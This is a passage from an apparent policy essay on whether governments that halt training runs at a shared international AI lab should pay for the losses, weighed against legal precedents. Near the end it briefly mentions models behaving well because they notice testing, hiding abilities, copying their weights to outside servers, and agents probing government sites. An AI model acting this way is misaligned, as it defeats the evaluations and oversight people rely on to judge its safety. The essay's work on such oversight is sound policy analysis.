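| 100,000 idle chips at $3 an hour | +$100.8m | $100.8m | Well, from usage logs and market prices |
| Half the chips move to equally valuable work | −$50.4m | $50.4m | The hours well, the value of the work less so |
| One in ten staff has nothing to do | +$3.8m | $54.2m | Fairly well |
| An hour of repeated work and a day of tests | +$7.5m | $61.7m | Well |
| 14 days of lost lead at $25 million a day | +$350m | $411.7m | Hardly at all |

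Lost lead makes up 85% of the final bill. If the members had valued it at $5 million a day, the total would be about $132 million. A charge that included lost lead would therefore mostly reflect the number the negotiators picked.

### Proving what would have happened

To claim for an actual loss, the other members would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the halt. Even an ordinary pause raises this problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one stage of training and would have moved its chips to the next stage anyway. If so, the pause would have cost it little or nothing.

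Courts face the same problem when they enforce an undertaking as to damages, a promise to compensate people harmed by an unjustified interim order. The High Court of Australia's *Commonwealth of Australia v Sanofi* (2024) shows how difficult this can be. Sanofi held an Australian patent on clopidogrel, a drug for people at risk of heart attacks and strokes. In September 2007 it gave the usual undertaking and won an interim injunction that stopped a rival, Apotex, from selling a generic version. An appeals court later revoked the patent.

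The Australian government subsidises medicines through a national scheme, and the price of clopidogrel would have fallen if Apotex had listed its version on the scheme. The government claimed about A$325 million for the higher subsidies it had paid. To win, it had to show that Apotex would probably have obtained a listing from April 2008 if the court had not granted the injunction.

Apotex's barrister had told the court in 2007 that the company intended to apply for a listing. But two events shortly before the injunction might have changed its plans, and the decision was up to Barry Sherman, who controlled the Apotex group. The government did not call him as a witness. After a 17-day trial, the judge was not persuaded that Apotex would have gone ahead. An appeals court agreed, and the High Court dismissed the government's final appeal by three to two, more than 17 years after the injunction.

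The government also argued that it needed to show only a plausible case, and that Sanofi should then have to produce evidence that Apotex would have stayed out of the market. The High Court refused to make this a fixed rule, but accepted that the burden of producing evidence can shift in some cases, for instance when only one side has access to the evidence.

Idle compute would be the easiest loss for members of a shared lab to prove, because the lab's own logs would record which chips stopped and when. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power. It would be harder to prove that the run would otherwise have continued, because a hardware fault might have interrupted it or the lab's managers might have stopped it themselves. OpenAI, for example, halted training twice within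 three months in 2026, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Lost lead would be the hardest to prove, because much of the evidence would be inside rival companies, some of them in countries with no reason to cooperate.

Sanofi would have owed at most about A$11 million of the claim even if the government had proved its case. Its undertaking covered losses from the interim injunction, but not from the final injunction that replaced it in August 2008. A treaty needs a similar cutoff. If one member halts a run and the lab's managers decide four days later to keep it stopped for their own reasons, the halting member should be liable for $28.8 million of idle compute in the example, not $101 million.

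### A fixed daily rate or proof of loss

A treaty could avoid most of this argument by setting a daily tariff in advance, as building contracts often do for late completion. A government would then know what each day of a halt might cost before it acted, and the other members would not need a 17-day trial to collect. A daily rate would also give a member that began to doubt its alarm a reason to end the halt early. However, the charges would have to stop at a deadline for the review, or the other members could prolong the proceedings to increase the bill.

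A tariff can charge for losses that never happened. Under a tariff, Sanofi would have paid even if Apotex had never planned to sell the drug. At a shared lab, a member that halts a run might pay for days when the run would have been down for repairs anyway. The treaty could exempt hours when the logs show that a run had already stopped, but a wider exception would bring back the dispute over what would have happened without the halt.

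A tariff in dollars could also go out of date quickly. The investor Tunguz reports that the rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in about six weeks in the spring of 2026. That increase would raise the cost of idling 100,000 of these chips for 14 days from $78 million to $166 million. The treaty could instead link the tariff to a published price. SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes for the H100, A100 and B200 that combine prices from many sellers. An average over the months before the halt would smooth out jumps. It would also keep the halt itself from affecting the rate, which could happen if a very large lab put its spare chips on the market.

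A sensible compromise would fix the price per chip-hour but measure the number of hours. The count could come from Dean and Larsen's scheme, in which companies would log every job and an outside auditor would check the totals. They argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That error would change a $101 million bill by about $6 million, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty about lost lead.

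If the halting member pays the full rate for every hour a chip sits idle, the other members have little reason to find other work for the chips, and might even leave them idle out of annoyance. The treaty could instead fix the charge on the assumption that the lab will reuse a set share of the chips, such as half. The lab would then gain if it reused more and lose if it reused fewer. The assumed share would have to be lower for a halt that shut down an entire data centre.

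Proof of actual loss might still be useful for reducing the bill, for example if the halting member could show that the lab had reused nearly all the chips. Letting the other members prove extra losses would be riskier, because a claim for lost lead over rivals could run to hundreds of millions of dollars, and a government could not estimate it before deciding whether to halt. A tariff that covered idle compute and restarting but not delay would leave some real losses unpaid. That is acceptable if the charge is meant to deter rather than compensate, and a cap could still limit the total.

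## Decide whether a government acting for safety should owe anything

A tariff can set the amount owed, but the treaty must still specify whether a government that halted the lab for safety should pay it. Public authorities often stop other people's work on safety grounds, and some of these stops prove mistaken. Courts and treaty negotiators have handled the resulting losses in very different ways.

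The usual argument for exempting an authority from liability is that it has to act before the evidence is complete. If it must pay for every false alarm, it may wait for proof, and by then people may have died. A court that awards damages also judges whether the policy was sensible, which many legal systems leave to officials and legislators.

On the other hand, a farmer whose crop rots because of a mistaken warning has done nothing wrong, and it seems unfair for a few growers to pay for everyone's protection. Liability also gives officials a reason to check their evidence. An exemption wide enough to cover honest mistakes may cover careless or dishonest decisions too.

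The fairness argument is weaker inside a shared lab, because the members are governments that accepted the right to halt when they joined, and they split the cost of idle compute according to their shares. The worry about dishonest decisions is stronger. A national agency answers to a legislature in the country that bears most of the loss, but if New Zealand halted a lab built on MacAskill's plan, American taxpayers would bear 52% of the cost and could not vote New Zealand's government out.

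### The tomato warning of 2008

In May 2008 New Mexico's health department told the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that several residents had caught a rare strain of salmonella. Interviews with patients pointed to raw tomatoes. By June 6 there were 145 cases in sixteen states, and 23 people had gone to hospital. The next day the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned consumers nationwide not to eat certain red tomatoes. Its notice listed places, including South Carolina, whose tomatoes had no link to the outbreak. But news reports left out the list, and FDA officials did not mention it when they spoke about the outbreak.

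The CDC later traced the strain to jalapeño and serrano peppers from Mexico, and the FDA withdrew its warning on July 17. Seaside Farm, which had harvested tomatoes in South Carolina while the warning was in force, sued the government for $15,036,293.95. It complained that the FDA had not tested any tomatoes before issuing the warning, and that no tomato in the United States had ever tested positive for the strain.

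In *Seaside Farm, Inc. v. United States of America*, Wilkinson (2016), writing for a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the claim, so no court decided whether the FDA had been careless. US law lets people sue the federal government for negligence but exempts "discretionary functions", which are decisions that involve judgment and public policy, even if an official abuses that discretion. A court first asks whether any statute, regulation or policy specified exactly what the agency had to do. If none did, it asks whether that kind of decision naturally involves policy, whatever the officials actually had in mind. The exemption covered the FDA because it may publicise information about food when it believes there is an imminent danger to health, and no rule required it to test tomatoes first.

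Despite the exemption, the government still faced a long case. The two sides spent three years arguing over documents, and the government handed over more than 25,000 pages. The appeals court ruled more than eight years after the warning. A treaty that exempts members who halt the lab would need a quick way to apply the exemption, or a small government might still fear the proceedings.

Wilkinson ends by arguing that liability would distort the government's work of protecting public health. If growers could sue over any warning that was too broad, too early or slightly inaccurate, they would "plague the agency with lawsuits". If the agency waited, consumers who fell ill could sue over the delay. This comes close to saying that liability would make officials slow to warn, but he describes pressure to warn quickly as well as pressure to wait, and he cites no evidence about how agencies behave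 when they can be sued.

In principle the two pressures could balance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a needless warning costs growers $100 million and a failure to warn about a real danger costs consumers $400 million. An agency that paid for both errors would save money by warning whenever the chance of danger was above 20%, which is also when a warning is worth its cost to society. If it paid only the growers, it would always save money by not warning.

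A charge for halting a shared lab has this second, lopsided form. The review body can see who stopped the lab, but it would struggle to discover which governments noticed a warning sign and kept quiet. The argument about caution is therefore stronger for the lab than for the FDA.

### Orders not to sell

Tomato growers in Florida and Georgia brought a different claim over the same warning, arguing that the government had taken their property. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. In *DiMare Fresh, Inc. v. United States*, Wallach (2015) rejected the claim because the FDA had only given out information. Demand collapsed, but the growers remained free to sell their tomatoes.

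Wallach contrasts the warning with an order not to sell, which would shut growers out of the market entirely. A halt is more like the order because it stops the work, but compensation would not necessarily follow. Courts weigh the economic impact of a restriction, the owner's expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. They also give governments the "greatest leeway" to act without paying when public health and safety are at stake.

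Takings law is an awkward model for the lab because whether the government was right does not affect whether it owes compensation. Wallach calls the accuracy of the FDA's warning "academic" to that question. Under such a rule, a member might owe as much for a halt that prevented a disaster as for one the review body did not uphold.

The exemption for discretionary decisions can cover orders as well as warnings. In March 1989 the FDA stopped imports of all Chilean fruit after investigators reported traces of cyanide in two grapes. The embargo caused severe hardship in Chile, according to *The Grapes of Wrath*, a law article on the exemption. Companies sued for damages and lost in a federal appeals court. When they asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the government argued against reopening the question in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1995), and it ended up owing them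 nothing.

### Germany's three-month reactor shutdown

German courts were less forgiving of a government-ordered shutdown after the Fukushima nuclear accident. On March 15, 2011, four days after the accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the premiers of the states with nuclear plants agreed that reactors that had started up before the end of 1980 would stay off for three months while experts reviewed the safety of every German reactor. On March 18, the state of Hesse ordered the utility RWE to shut down its Biblis A reactor and keep Biblis B off.

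RWE went to court on April 1. In February 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled the orders unlawful on two independent grounds. The state had not given RWE a proper hearing. The orders also failed on substance, because the legal conditions for a shutdown were not met, the ministry had not exercised its discretion properly, and the measure was disproportionate. The Hesse parliament's inquiry report covers the main events (Hessischer Landtag, *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1*, 2016).

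In December 2013 the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest administrative court, refused Hesse's attempt to appeal. It relied only on the missing hearing, which was enough to support the ruling, so it never decided whether three months without the reactors had been a reasonable response to Fukushima.

RWE then sued Hesse and the federal government for about €235 million. Other utilities also brought claims, and Clean Energy Wire's *Legal disputes over nuclear phase out* put the total at €875 million, including €380 million for E.ON. EnBW wanted €261 million. Both E.ON and EnBW lost in 2016 because they had not challenged the shutdown promptly, as DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim* explains. EnBW had said in April 2011 that it doubted the shutdown was legal but would not contest it in court, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*.

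The rule that defeated them would be useful at a shared lab, where a member that wants compensation for a halt could be required to object within a day or two. Otherwise it might say nothing while the losses grew, then claim that the halt had been unjustified all along.

RWE had sued in time, but its claim never reached a final judgment. In December 2016 the utilities announced that they would withdraw their suits over the shutdown (Vogt and Heil, 2016, *Atomkraftbetreiber kündigen Klagerücknahmen an*). *Nuclear utilities waive claims / Scrap bonus for combustion engines?* (Thalman, Wehrmann and Wettengel, 2016) cites an estimate that these claims were worth €600 million to €800 million. The withdrawal was part of a larger deal in which the companies paid about €23 billion and the state took over responsibility for storing nuclear waste. RWE later told investors that it had agreed to give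 up its claim over the shutdown. The government's payments under a 2021 contract were for a separate dispute over the permanent nuclear phase-out.

Biblis is therefore a precedent for holding a safety stop unlawful, but not for making a government pay for one. It also shows how parties can bargain a claim away. Members of a shared lab would have many other disputes with each other, and could easily drop a claim over a halt as part of a deal about something else.

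At a full trial, RWE might have had as much trouble proving its case as the Australian government had in the Sanofi case, because Biblis B was already shut down for maintenance that RWE had planned to finish on May 22. If the work had ended on time, the order would have kept that reactor shut down for only about four of the thirteen weeks it covered.

### Who would have paid for Biblis

Hesse's leaders say they asked about liability before they acted. Volker Bouffier, the state's premier, testified that he had wanted to know who would be responsible if the utilities resisted, and that the federal government had promised not to abandon the states. Another witness recalled that Bouffier returned from Berlin saying the federal government would cover the states' liability. Merkel could not confirm any such promise and said that compensation had played no part in the meeting. Hessischer Landtag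 records that her office took no minutes.

Bouffier's account somewhat supports the argument about caution, since he apparently wanted cover before issuing an order that might prove expensive. But Hesse issued the order within a week of the accident, with only a disputed verbal promise behind it. Its officials also didn't believe they were taking a large financial risk. Lucia Puttrich, then environment minister, testified that everyone had expected the utilities to cooperate. The episode therefore can't show how a government behaves when it expects to have to pay.

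The Biblis cases show that care at the start can cost little compared with a dispute. An outside law firm charged Hesse €1,090.84 for advice on the two days before and during the issue of the orders, according to Hessischer Landtag's *Gerichts- und Anwaltskosten aus den Biblis-Urteilen* (2014). The ministry later calculated RWE's legal costs in the cases at €958,193.70. A proper hearing might not have saved the orders, because the Hesse court found other faults, but it would have removed the fault that ended the state's appeal.

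Waiting for a hearing would be dangerous if a training run seemed about to get out of control. A treaty could instead let a member halt the run first and explain itself within, say, 24 hours, with a modest fixed charge for missing the deadline. A government can explain itself in time even if its evidence is uncertain, so the charge should do little to discourage honest alarms.

### Charging only for abuse

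Arms-control negotiators faced a problem closer to the lab's, because they had to give states a right that some could misuse. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions and lets a member that suspects a secret test ask for an inspection on the suspect's territory. During the negotiations, some states feared that others would use inspections to gather intelligence.

The treaty is not in force because several states that must ratify it have not done so, but its rules are still a useful model. A request for an inspection goes to the Executive Council, which has 51 members and must decide within 96 hours. According to *Article IV*, a US government analysis of the treaty, some negotiators wanted inspections to go ahead unless the council voted to stop them, while others wanted the council to vote in favour first. They settled on requiring 30 votes in favour.

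If the council rejects a request or ends an inspection because the request is frivolous or abusive, paragraph 67 requires it to decide whether to penalize the requesting state. It can make the state pay for preparations by the treaty's staff, or suspend the state's right to request inspections or to serve on the council. Preparations begin as soon as a valid request arrives, so there may be a few days of costs even if the council rejects the request.

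A state owes nothing merely because it loses the vote. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, states must refrain from "unfounded or abusive" requests, but paragraph 67 penalises only frivolous or abusive ones. A government that misread a seismic signal in good faith should therefore be safe from penalty. The council can also review, after an inspection ends, whether the requesting state abused its right.

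The voting rules also protect the requesting state, because they make it much easier to refuse an inspection than to punish the state that asked for it. A request fails if 22 of the 51 council members withhold their votes. A penalty would presumably count as a decision of substance, which normally needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 34.

Common funds pay for ordinary inspections. Members share the organisation's running costs using a scale based on the United Nations' own, which partly reflects what each country can afford. A state that sends an observer to an inspection it requested pays for that observer's stay. Otherwise, an honest request costs it no more than its usual contribution.

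The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar rule for challenge inspections, which one member can demand at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. Under Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The council later considers whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether that state should bear any of the costs.

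No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, despite several public accusations of cheating. The cost clause is probably not the main reason, because it covers only abuse and the sums would be small for most governments. A state that demanded an inspection would be openly accusing another government of breaking the treaty, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. It could instead raise its suspicions privately or ask for clarification under the convention's milder procedures.

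The test-ban clause has never applied, and there has never been a request to judge under the chemical-weapons clause, so nobody can say whether such penalties deter bad requests without deterring good ones. The record suggests that governments may leave an emergency right unused even when an honest mistake would cost them almost nothing, so exempting honest halts might not be enough to get members to use their right.

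Under the test-ban treaty, the council also votes before inspectors enter the country, so an abusive request wastes only some preparations. A halt is reviewed only afterwards, so an abusive one could cause far greater losses. Paragraph 67 supports charging for abuse, but it is not a precedent for making the abuser pay for all the resulting losses.

### Paying for a reasonable mistake

Under Article 110 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading or a few other offences. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss, even if the warship's captain acted properly.

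The same convention has a narrower rule for seizing a ship on suspicion of piracy. Article 106 makes the seizing state liable if it acted "without adequate grounds". Negotiators could therefore base liability on whether the suspicion was true or on whether it was reasonable.

Article 110 is the clearest treaty precedent for charging a government that made an honest mistake. Injunction law often holds private litigants strictly liable too, meaning they must pay even without proof of fault. But a boarding usually delays one ship, whose owner had no say in the decision. Halting a lab could cost many times as much, and the other members would already have agreed to share the risk. A navy can also decline to board a ship on weak suspicion with little danger to its own country, whereas a government that ignores a doubtful warning at the lab might be risking a catastrophe.

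### Which rule suits a shared lab

The four models give very different results for the same halt. The table uses the earlier example of a 14-day halt with half the chips reused, which wastes $50.4 million of computing time. The halting member owns 2% of the lab, so it loses about $1 million through its own share under every model. The table shows what it would owe the other members on top of that.

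| Model | Closest precedent | Owed for an honest mistake | Owed for an abusive halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debt | The US tomato warning | Nothing | Nothing |
| Common funds | Ordinary test-ban inspections | Nothing beyond its usual contribution | Nothing beyond its usual contribution |
| Debt for abuse only | The test-ban and chemical-weapons clauses | Nothing | Up to $49.4 million |
| Debt for every mistake | Wrongly boarded ships | $49.4 million | $49.4 million |

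The first two models have nearly the same effect on the member states. The members own the lab together, so they already share the cost of a halt, and a common fund would mostly repay them with their own money. The fund would matter for people who lose money without having a vote. Under MacAskill's plan, outside investors could own up to 23% of the lab, and their share of the loss would be about $11.6 million. Governments could repay that from common funds without charging the halting member, but they might reasonably refuse, since investors would know about the right to halt when they bought their shares.

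Imposing no debt would best protect members who raise honest alarms, but it would also let a member stop the lab for bargaining power at a cost to itself of $1 million. If members owed a debt for every mistake, New Zealand would risk $49.4 million by raising an honest alarm, which could discourage it from doing so.

Charging only for abuse seems the best starting point, but abuse is hard to prove. A government that wants leverage will describe its halt as a safety measure, and the other members may be reluctant to accuse an ally of lying. If the treaty demands clear evidence of bad faith, the government may never have to pay. The lesser charge for failing to explain a halt on time would help, because the review body could impose it without judging anyone's motives.

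The test-ban treaty's other penalties need more care. Suspending a member's right to halt the lab would stop it from misusing that right again, but could also keep it from acting on a later danger that no other government had noticed. Suspending its right to sit on the review body would be safer, because the member would lose influence over other countries' halts but could still call one itself.

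## Define a halt that was not upheld

Suppose a member halts a training run because the model behaved strangely in a test, and the review body lets the run restart two weeks later. The review body may have disproved the danger, perhaps by tracing the behaviour to a fault in the test. It may have found the danger neither proved nor disproved. Or it may have found that the member acted in bad faith and never believed the model was dangerous. A treaty that charged for every halt "not upheld" would treat all three cases alike.

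The definition of "not upheld" greatly affects who pays. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments halt 100 runs, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are safe. Six of the safe runs are halted to gain leverage, and the other 94 halts are honest. The review body proves the danger in six of the dangerous runs and disproves it in 30 of the safe ones, including two that were halted for leverage. It cannot settle the other 64 cases. It proves bad faith in three cases.

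| A member pays if | Members that pay | Honest | Obstructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review body disproves the danger | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| The review body does not find the danger proved | 94 | 88 | 6 |
| The review body proves bad faith | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The second rule charges every obstructive member, but also 88 of the 94 honest ones, including four that stopped dangerous runs. The first burdens honest members less but misses most of the obstructive ones, because a government's motives have little to do with how easily engineers can clear a model.

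### The right to act all along

In *Emerald Partners v. Berlin* (1997), Delaware's Court of Chancery had to choose between similar meanings of "wrongfully enjoined". The court had blocked a merger in 1988 between an oil company and thirteen firms owned by one businessman. The state's Supreme Court lifted the injunction five months later, and the companies merged the same day. They then claimed damages for the delay under a rule that protects anyone wrongfully enjoined. Emerald, which had asked for the injunction, replied that an injunction is wrongful only if the applicant lied or suppressed evidence. An English case from 1882 gave this view some support.

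The judge found Emerald's reading attractive, since to him "wrongful" suggested something more sinister than a mistake. But Delaware's rule copied the federal one, and federal courts had read it differently. They treat an injunction as wrongful if the restrained party had a right all along to do what the court forbade, even if the applicant was honest and the first judge decided sensibly on the evidence available. An injunction can also count as wrongful when no court has settled the underlying dispute, for example because the applicant dropped the case.

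At a shared lab, the equivalent rule would treat a halt as wrongful whenever the run had been safe. Drafters should be wary of also copying the rule on dropped cases. If withdrawing a halt counted as losing, a government that began to doubt its alarm might keep the lab stopped in the hope of a favourable verdict. But if withdrawing always closed the case, an obstructive member could stop the lab for 13 days and withdraw just before the review. The treaty could let members withdraw without penalty by default, but allow any other member to ask for a review within a few days.

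Even a wrongful injunction does not always lead to payment. Lexplug's *Coyne-Delany Co. v. Capital Development Board* summarises an important case about toilet valves in an Illinois prison. Coyne-Delany's valves malfunctioned, and so did their redesigned replacements. The state's building board therefore told bidders for the next phase to use a competitor's valves. Coyne-Delany sued in 1979 and won an order that stopped the board from opening the bids. According to Quimbee's *Coyne-Delany Co. v. Capital Development Board*, the board asked for a $50,000 bond because delay could be expensive, but the court set it at $5,000.

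An appeals court later held that Coyne-Delany had no valid claim, but the trial judge refused to award the board any damages. In 1983 Judge Richard Posner wrote for the appeals court that a plaintiff's good faith was not reason enough to refuse damages. He said courts should presume that a wrongly restrained party can recover its losses, up to the value of the bond, unless there is a good reason not to. Relevant factors might include the parties' resources, the restrained party's efforts to limit its losses, or a change in the law after the injunction. Some federal courts are stricter and give judges no discretion to reduce damages that a party can prove.

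Posner thought the presumption would discourage people from seeking injunctions on "flimsy (though not necessarily frivolous) grounds". That is a benefit in most commercial disputes, but at a shared lab, some warnings that look flimsy may be the only ones anyone gets. His exceptions are easier to apply to a shared lab. A review body could reduce the bill if the lab made no effort to reuse its chips, or if the members tightened the test for a valid halt after the member had halted the lab.

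### Two rulings in Europe

European Union law gives judges more freedom. Under a 2004 directive, they can order "appropriate compensation" after an interim order lapses or a court finds that nobody infringed the patent. In *Bayer v Richter Gedeon* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether this compensation was automatic.

Richter began selling contraceptives in Hungary in 2009, while Bayer's patent application was pending, and Exeltis entered the market the next year. Bayer obtained its patent in October 2010 and later won a court order that stopped both companies' sales from August 2011. An appeals court set the order aside within two months because of procedural faults, and the patent later proved invalid. Richter and Exeltis claimed compensation, but under Hungarian law they could be denied it if they had failed to take reasonable steps to avoid their losses.

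The Court of Justice allowed the Hungarian rule. It reasoned that a request for an interim order is unjustified mainly when waiting would carry no risk of irreparable harm. A court's later decision to lift the order does not by itself make the request unjustified, because patent owners might then be afraid to ask for protection. But the national court must be able to consider all the circumstances and check that the applicant did not abuse the procedure. Krens and Jansen, in *No automatic compensation for a wrongful PI, rules the CJEU*, took the ruling to mean that compensation is due when the request was unjustified at the time.

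That seemed to threaten the rule in countries such as Finland, where applicants are strictly liable for unnecessary interim orders (IPKat, 2024). Gilead had obtained an injunction there against Mylan in a dispute over Truvada, an HIV drug, according to JUVE Patent. The injunction relied on a certificate extending Gilead's protection for the drug, but the certificate turned out to be invalid. The Finnish court asked whether it could still make Gilead pay without proof of fault. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, thought it could not.

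In January 2024 the judges ruled that it could, because the directive sets a minimum standard and lets each country choose between strict liability and liability for fault. Under either rule, courts must be able to adjust the sum to the circumstances, including any contribution the restrained party made to its own loss. Mondaq reports that Belgian courts had already chosen liability for fault, partly because strict liability might discourage applicants. The Finnish court had also asked whether to judge an applicant only on what was known when it obtained the order. The judges left that question open because it needed an answer only if EU law ruled out strict liability.

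A commentator objected in Wolters Kluwer's *The CJEU judgment of 11 January 2024 in Gilead v. Mylan* (2024) that a request can only be justified or unjustified on the day someone makes it. An anonymous reader disagreed, noting that Germany also has strict liability. A full trial there usually takes a year or two, and an applicant who prefers a faster procedure with a lower standard of proof should accept the risk of being wrong.

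The reader's argument works well for patents, because a patent owner can often wait for a trial and collect damages afterwards. But a government that thinks a model is about to escape human control cannot choose a slower procedure. The European concern with irreparable harm therefore suits a safety halt better than the American test does.

The power to adjust the sum would be useful under any test. In the earlier example, a 14-day halt wastes $50.4 million, or $3.6 million a day, after the lab reuses half its chips. If the lab's managers withheld records that would have settled the alarm in two days, they caused the last 12 days of the halt. The review body could then subtract $43.2 million from the loss before deciding what the halting member owes.

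### Giving up the gains

Grosskopf and Medina (2009), in *Remedies for Wrongfully-Issued Preliminary Injunctions*, argue for a different remedy, in which an applicant whose injunction proves wrongful gives up whatever it gained at the defendant's expense, regardless of how much the defendant lost. A company that kept a rival off the market, for example, would hand over the extra profit. It may be unjustified to make the company pay for all the harm it caused.

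The proposal rests on the idea that going to court is socially useful, much as raising a safety alarm is. Full liability might discourage it, while complete immunity would invite people to sue for undeserved benefits. Making applicants surrender their gains removes that motive without affecting proper reasons to sue. This would be a reform, since US courts reject most claims for such gains.

The idea fits a shared lab well. A government that halted a run only because it feared a disaster would have gained nothing, so it would owe nothing if it turned out to be wrong, whatever the halt cost the other members and however poor the government was. A member that halted a run to obstruct the others would lose the benefit it sought.

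Making a member surrender its concessions only if it loses the review would not quite deter an obstructive member, though. Suppose a government expects $50 million in concessions from a halt and has a 10% chance of winning the review. It would keep $5 million on average, while its 2% share of the idle compute would cost it about $1 million. A further $5 million charge for losing would cost it $4.5 million on average and make the halt unprofitable. An honest member would then risk $5 million, compared with the $49.4 million it would owe if it had to compensate everyone.

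The halting member's gains are harder to identify and value. Concessions in a trade dispute have no obvious price, and a government would be unlikely to admit that it had stopped the lab to obtain them. The treaty could avoid the need to price these concessions by letting members cancel any they made to get a halt lifted. But if the halting member used the delay to advance a secret national programme, it could not give the time back.

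### Nine false alarms in ten

Any test based on whether the danger was real has a basic difficulty. Suppose the same warning sign appears in ten training runs, and one of them is dangerous. That run would cause $20 billion of harm, while each needless halt wastes $50.4 million. Halting all ten runs prevents the $20 billion of harm and wastes about $454 million on the nine safe ones, so the members avoid about $44 of harm for every dollar they waste.

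Yet even if the panel makes no mistakes, nine of the ten reviews find no danger. The governments behind all ten halts had the same evidence and made the same sensible decision, but nine of them are billed $49.4 million.

As in the earlier example, a member with a 2% stake may then say nothing. Each halt is much cheaper here, but compensating the others would bring the member's average cost to $45.4 million, more than the $40 million of harm it would avoid.

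The review body can't reliably judge a member's good faith from its record over several halts. A government that acts only on warnings with a one-in-ten chance of being right has a 35% chance of being wrong ten times in a row. Any one member would probably halt the lab far fewer than ten times, so a run of false alarms would be weak evidence of bad faith.

### When the review cannot find an answer

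The arithmetic depends on someone eventually learning whether the run was dangerous. Recent attempts to assess AI models suggest that this will often be impossible, at least when the alarm is about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of its own models that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that conclusion for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling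 out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A panel with the same evidence could not honestly have found such a danger proved or disproved. One reason is that a model may behave well because it has noticed it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that models have abilities they do not reveal.

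Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. A lab's own review body could inspect the model and question the engineers, but greater access does not guarantee an answer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain.

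In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. If a member had halted the lab over that threshold, a panel that required proof of catastrophe would have ruled against the member, while a panel that required only a plausible warning would probably have upheld the halt.

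Such reviews can also be slow. Jurkovic and colleagues' review appeared more than nine weeks after Anthropic's report, so a 14-day halt would have ended long before a comparable study was ready.

Some alarms would be much easier to settle. If a government believed that a model had copied its weights to an outside server, network records might show within days whether it had. The inconclusive cases would mostly concern what a model might do later or would do if nobody were watching, and these are among the main reasons for wanting a right to halt.

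When a panel can't decide, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. In the example of 100 halts, 94 members pay if the halting member must prove the danger, but only 30 pay if the others must prove that the run was safe. The burden of proof would therefore decide 64 of the cases.

The treaty can avoid some of this difficulty by separating the decision to restart a run from the decision about payment. The review body might let a run continue because nobody has confirmed the danger, without finding that the member was wrong to stop it. Injunction law links the two questions much more closely, since in US federal courts the reversal of an injunction is enough to make it wrongful.

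### Judging the evidence at the time

The alternative is to judge the halting member on the evidence it had when it acted. The review body would consider whether a careful government could have reached the same decision, and would disregard anything the lab discovered later.

Under a rule based only on the evidence, a government that stopped a dangerous run on a hunch would absurdly owe money to the countries it had saved. The treaty could avoid this by charging a member only if its evidence was weak and the review body did not find the danger proved. The table compares the rules.

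| Evidence when the member acted | Was the danger proved? | Outcome test | Evidence test | Both must fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| Strong | No | Pays | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| Weak | Yes | Owes nothing | Pays | Owes nothing |
| Weak | No | Pays | Pays | Pays |

Critics of an evidence test would object that it would encourage members to halt on weak evidence. With $20 billion at stake and $50.4 million to lose, a halt is worth its cost whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.25%, or one in 400. Nobody can measure a risk that small for a new model, and competent officials could argue that almost any run exceeds that threshold. A test that only weighed expected costs and benefits would therefore excuse nearly every member that halted a run.

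The members could instead agree in advance on events that justify a halt, such as a model leaving its test environment or failing a specified safety test. A halt after one of these events would count as reasonable unless another member showed otherwise. A member could still halt the lab over another warning, but it would have to explain why the warning was serious. This rule would reverse the presumption in *Coyne-Delany* for the agreed events and keep it for other warnings, so a member facing an unforeseen danger would have less protection.

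An evidence test is also harder to police, because everyone can see the outcome of a run but only the halting member knows what its officials had read and believed. That member could leave out a report that contradicted its case, or stop the lab before checking the alarm for fear of learning that it was false. Some of the best evidence may come from spies, and a government might rather pay the charge than reveal its source.

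The written explanation due within 24 hours would help because it would record the member's reasons before anyone knew the result. The member could submit secret material in a sealed file for a few cleared reviewers. The treaty could also draw on Emerald's losing argument and define bad faith as making a false statement or suppressing a report, since either is easier to prove than a secret motive. It could then attach the largest charge to bad faith.

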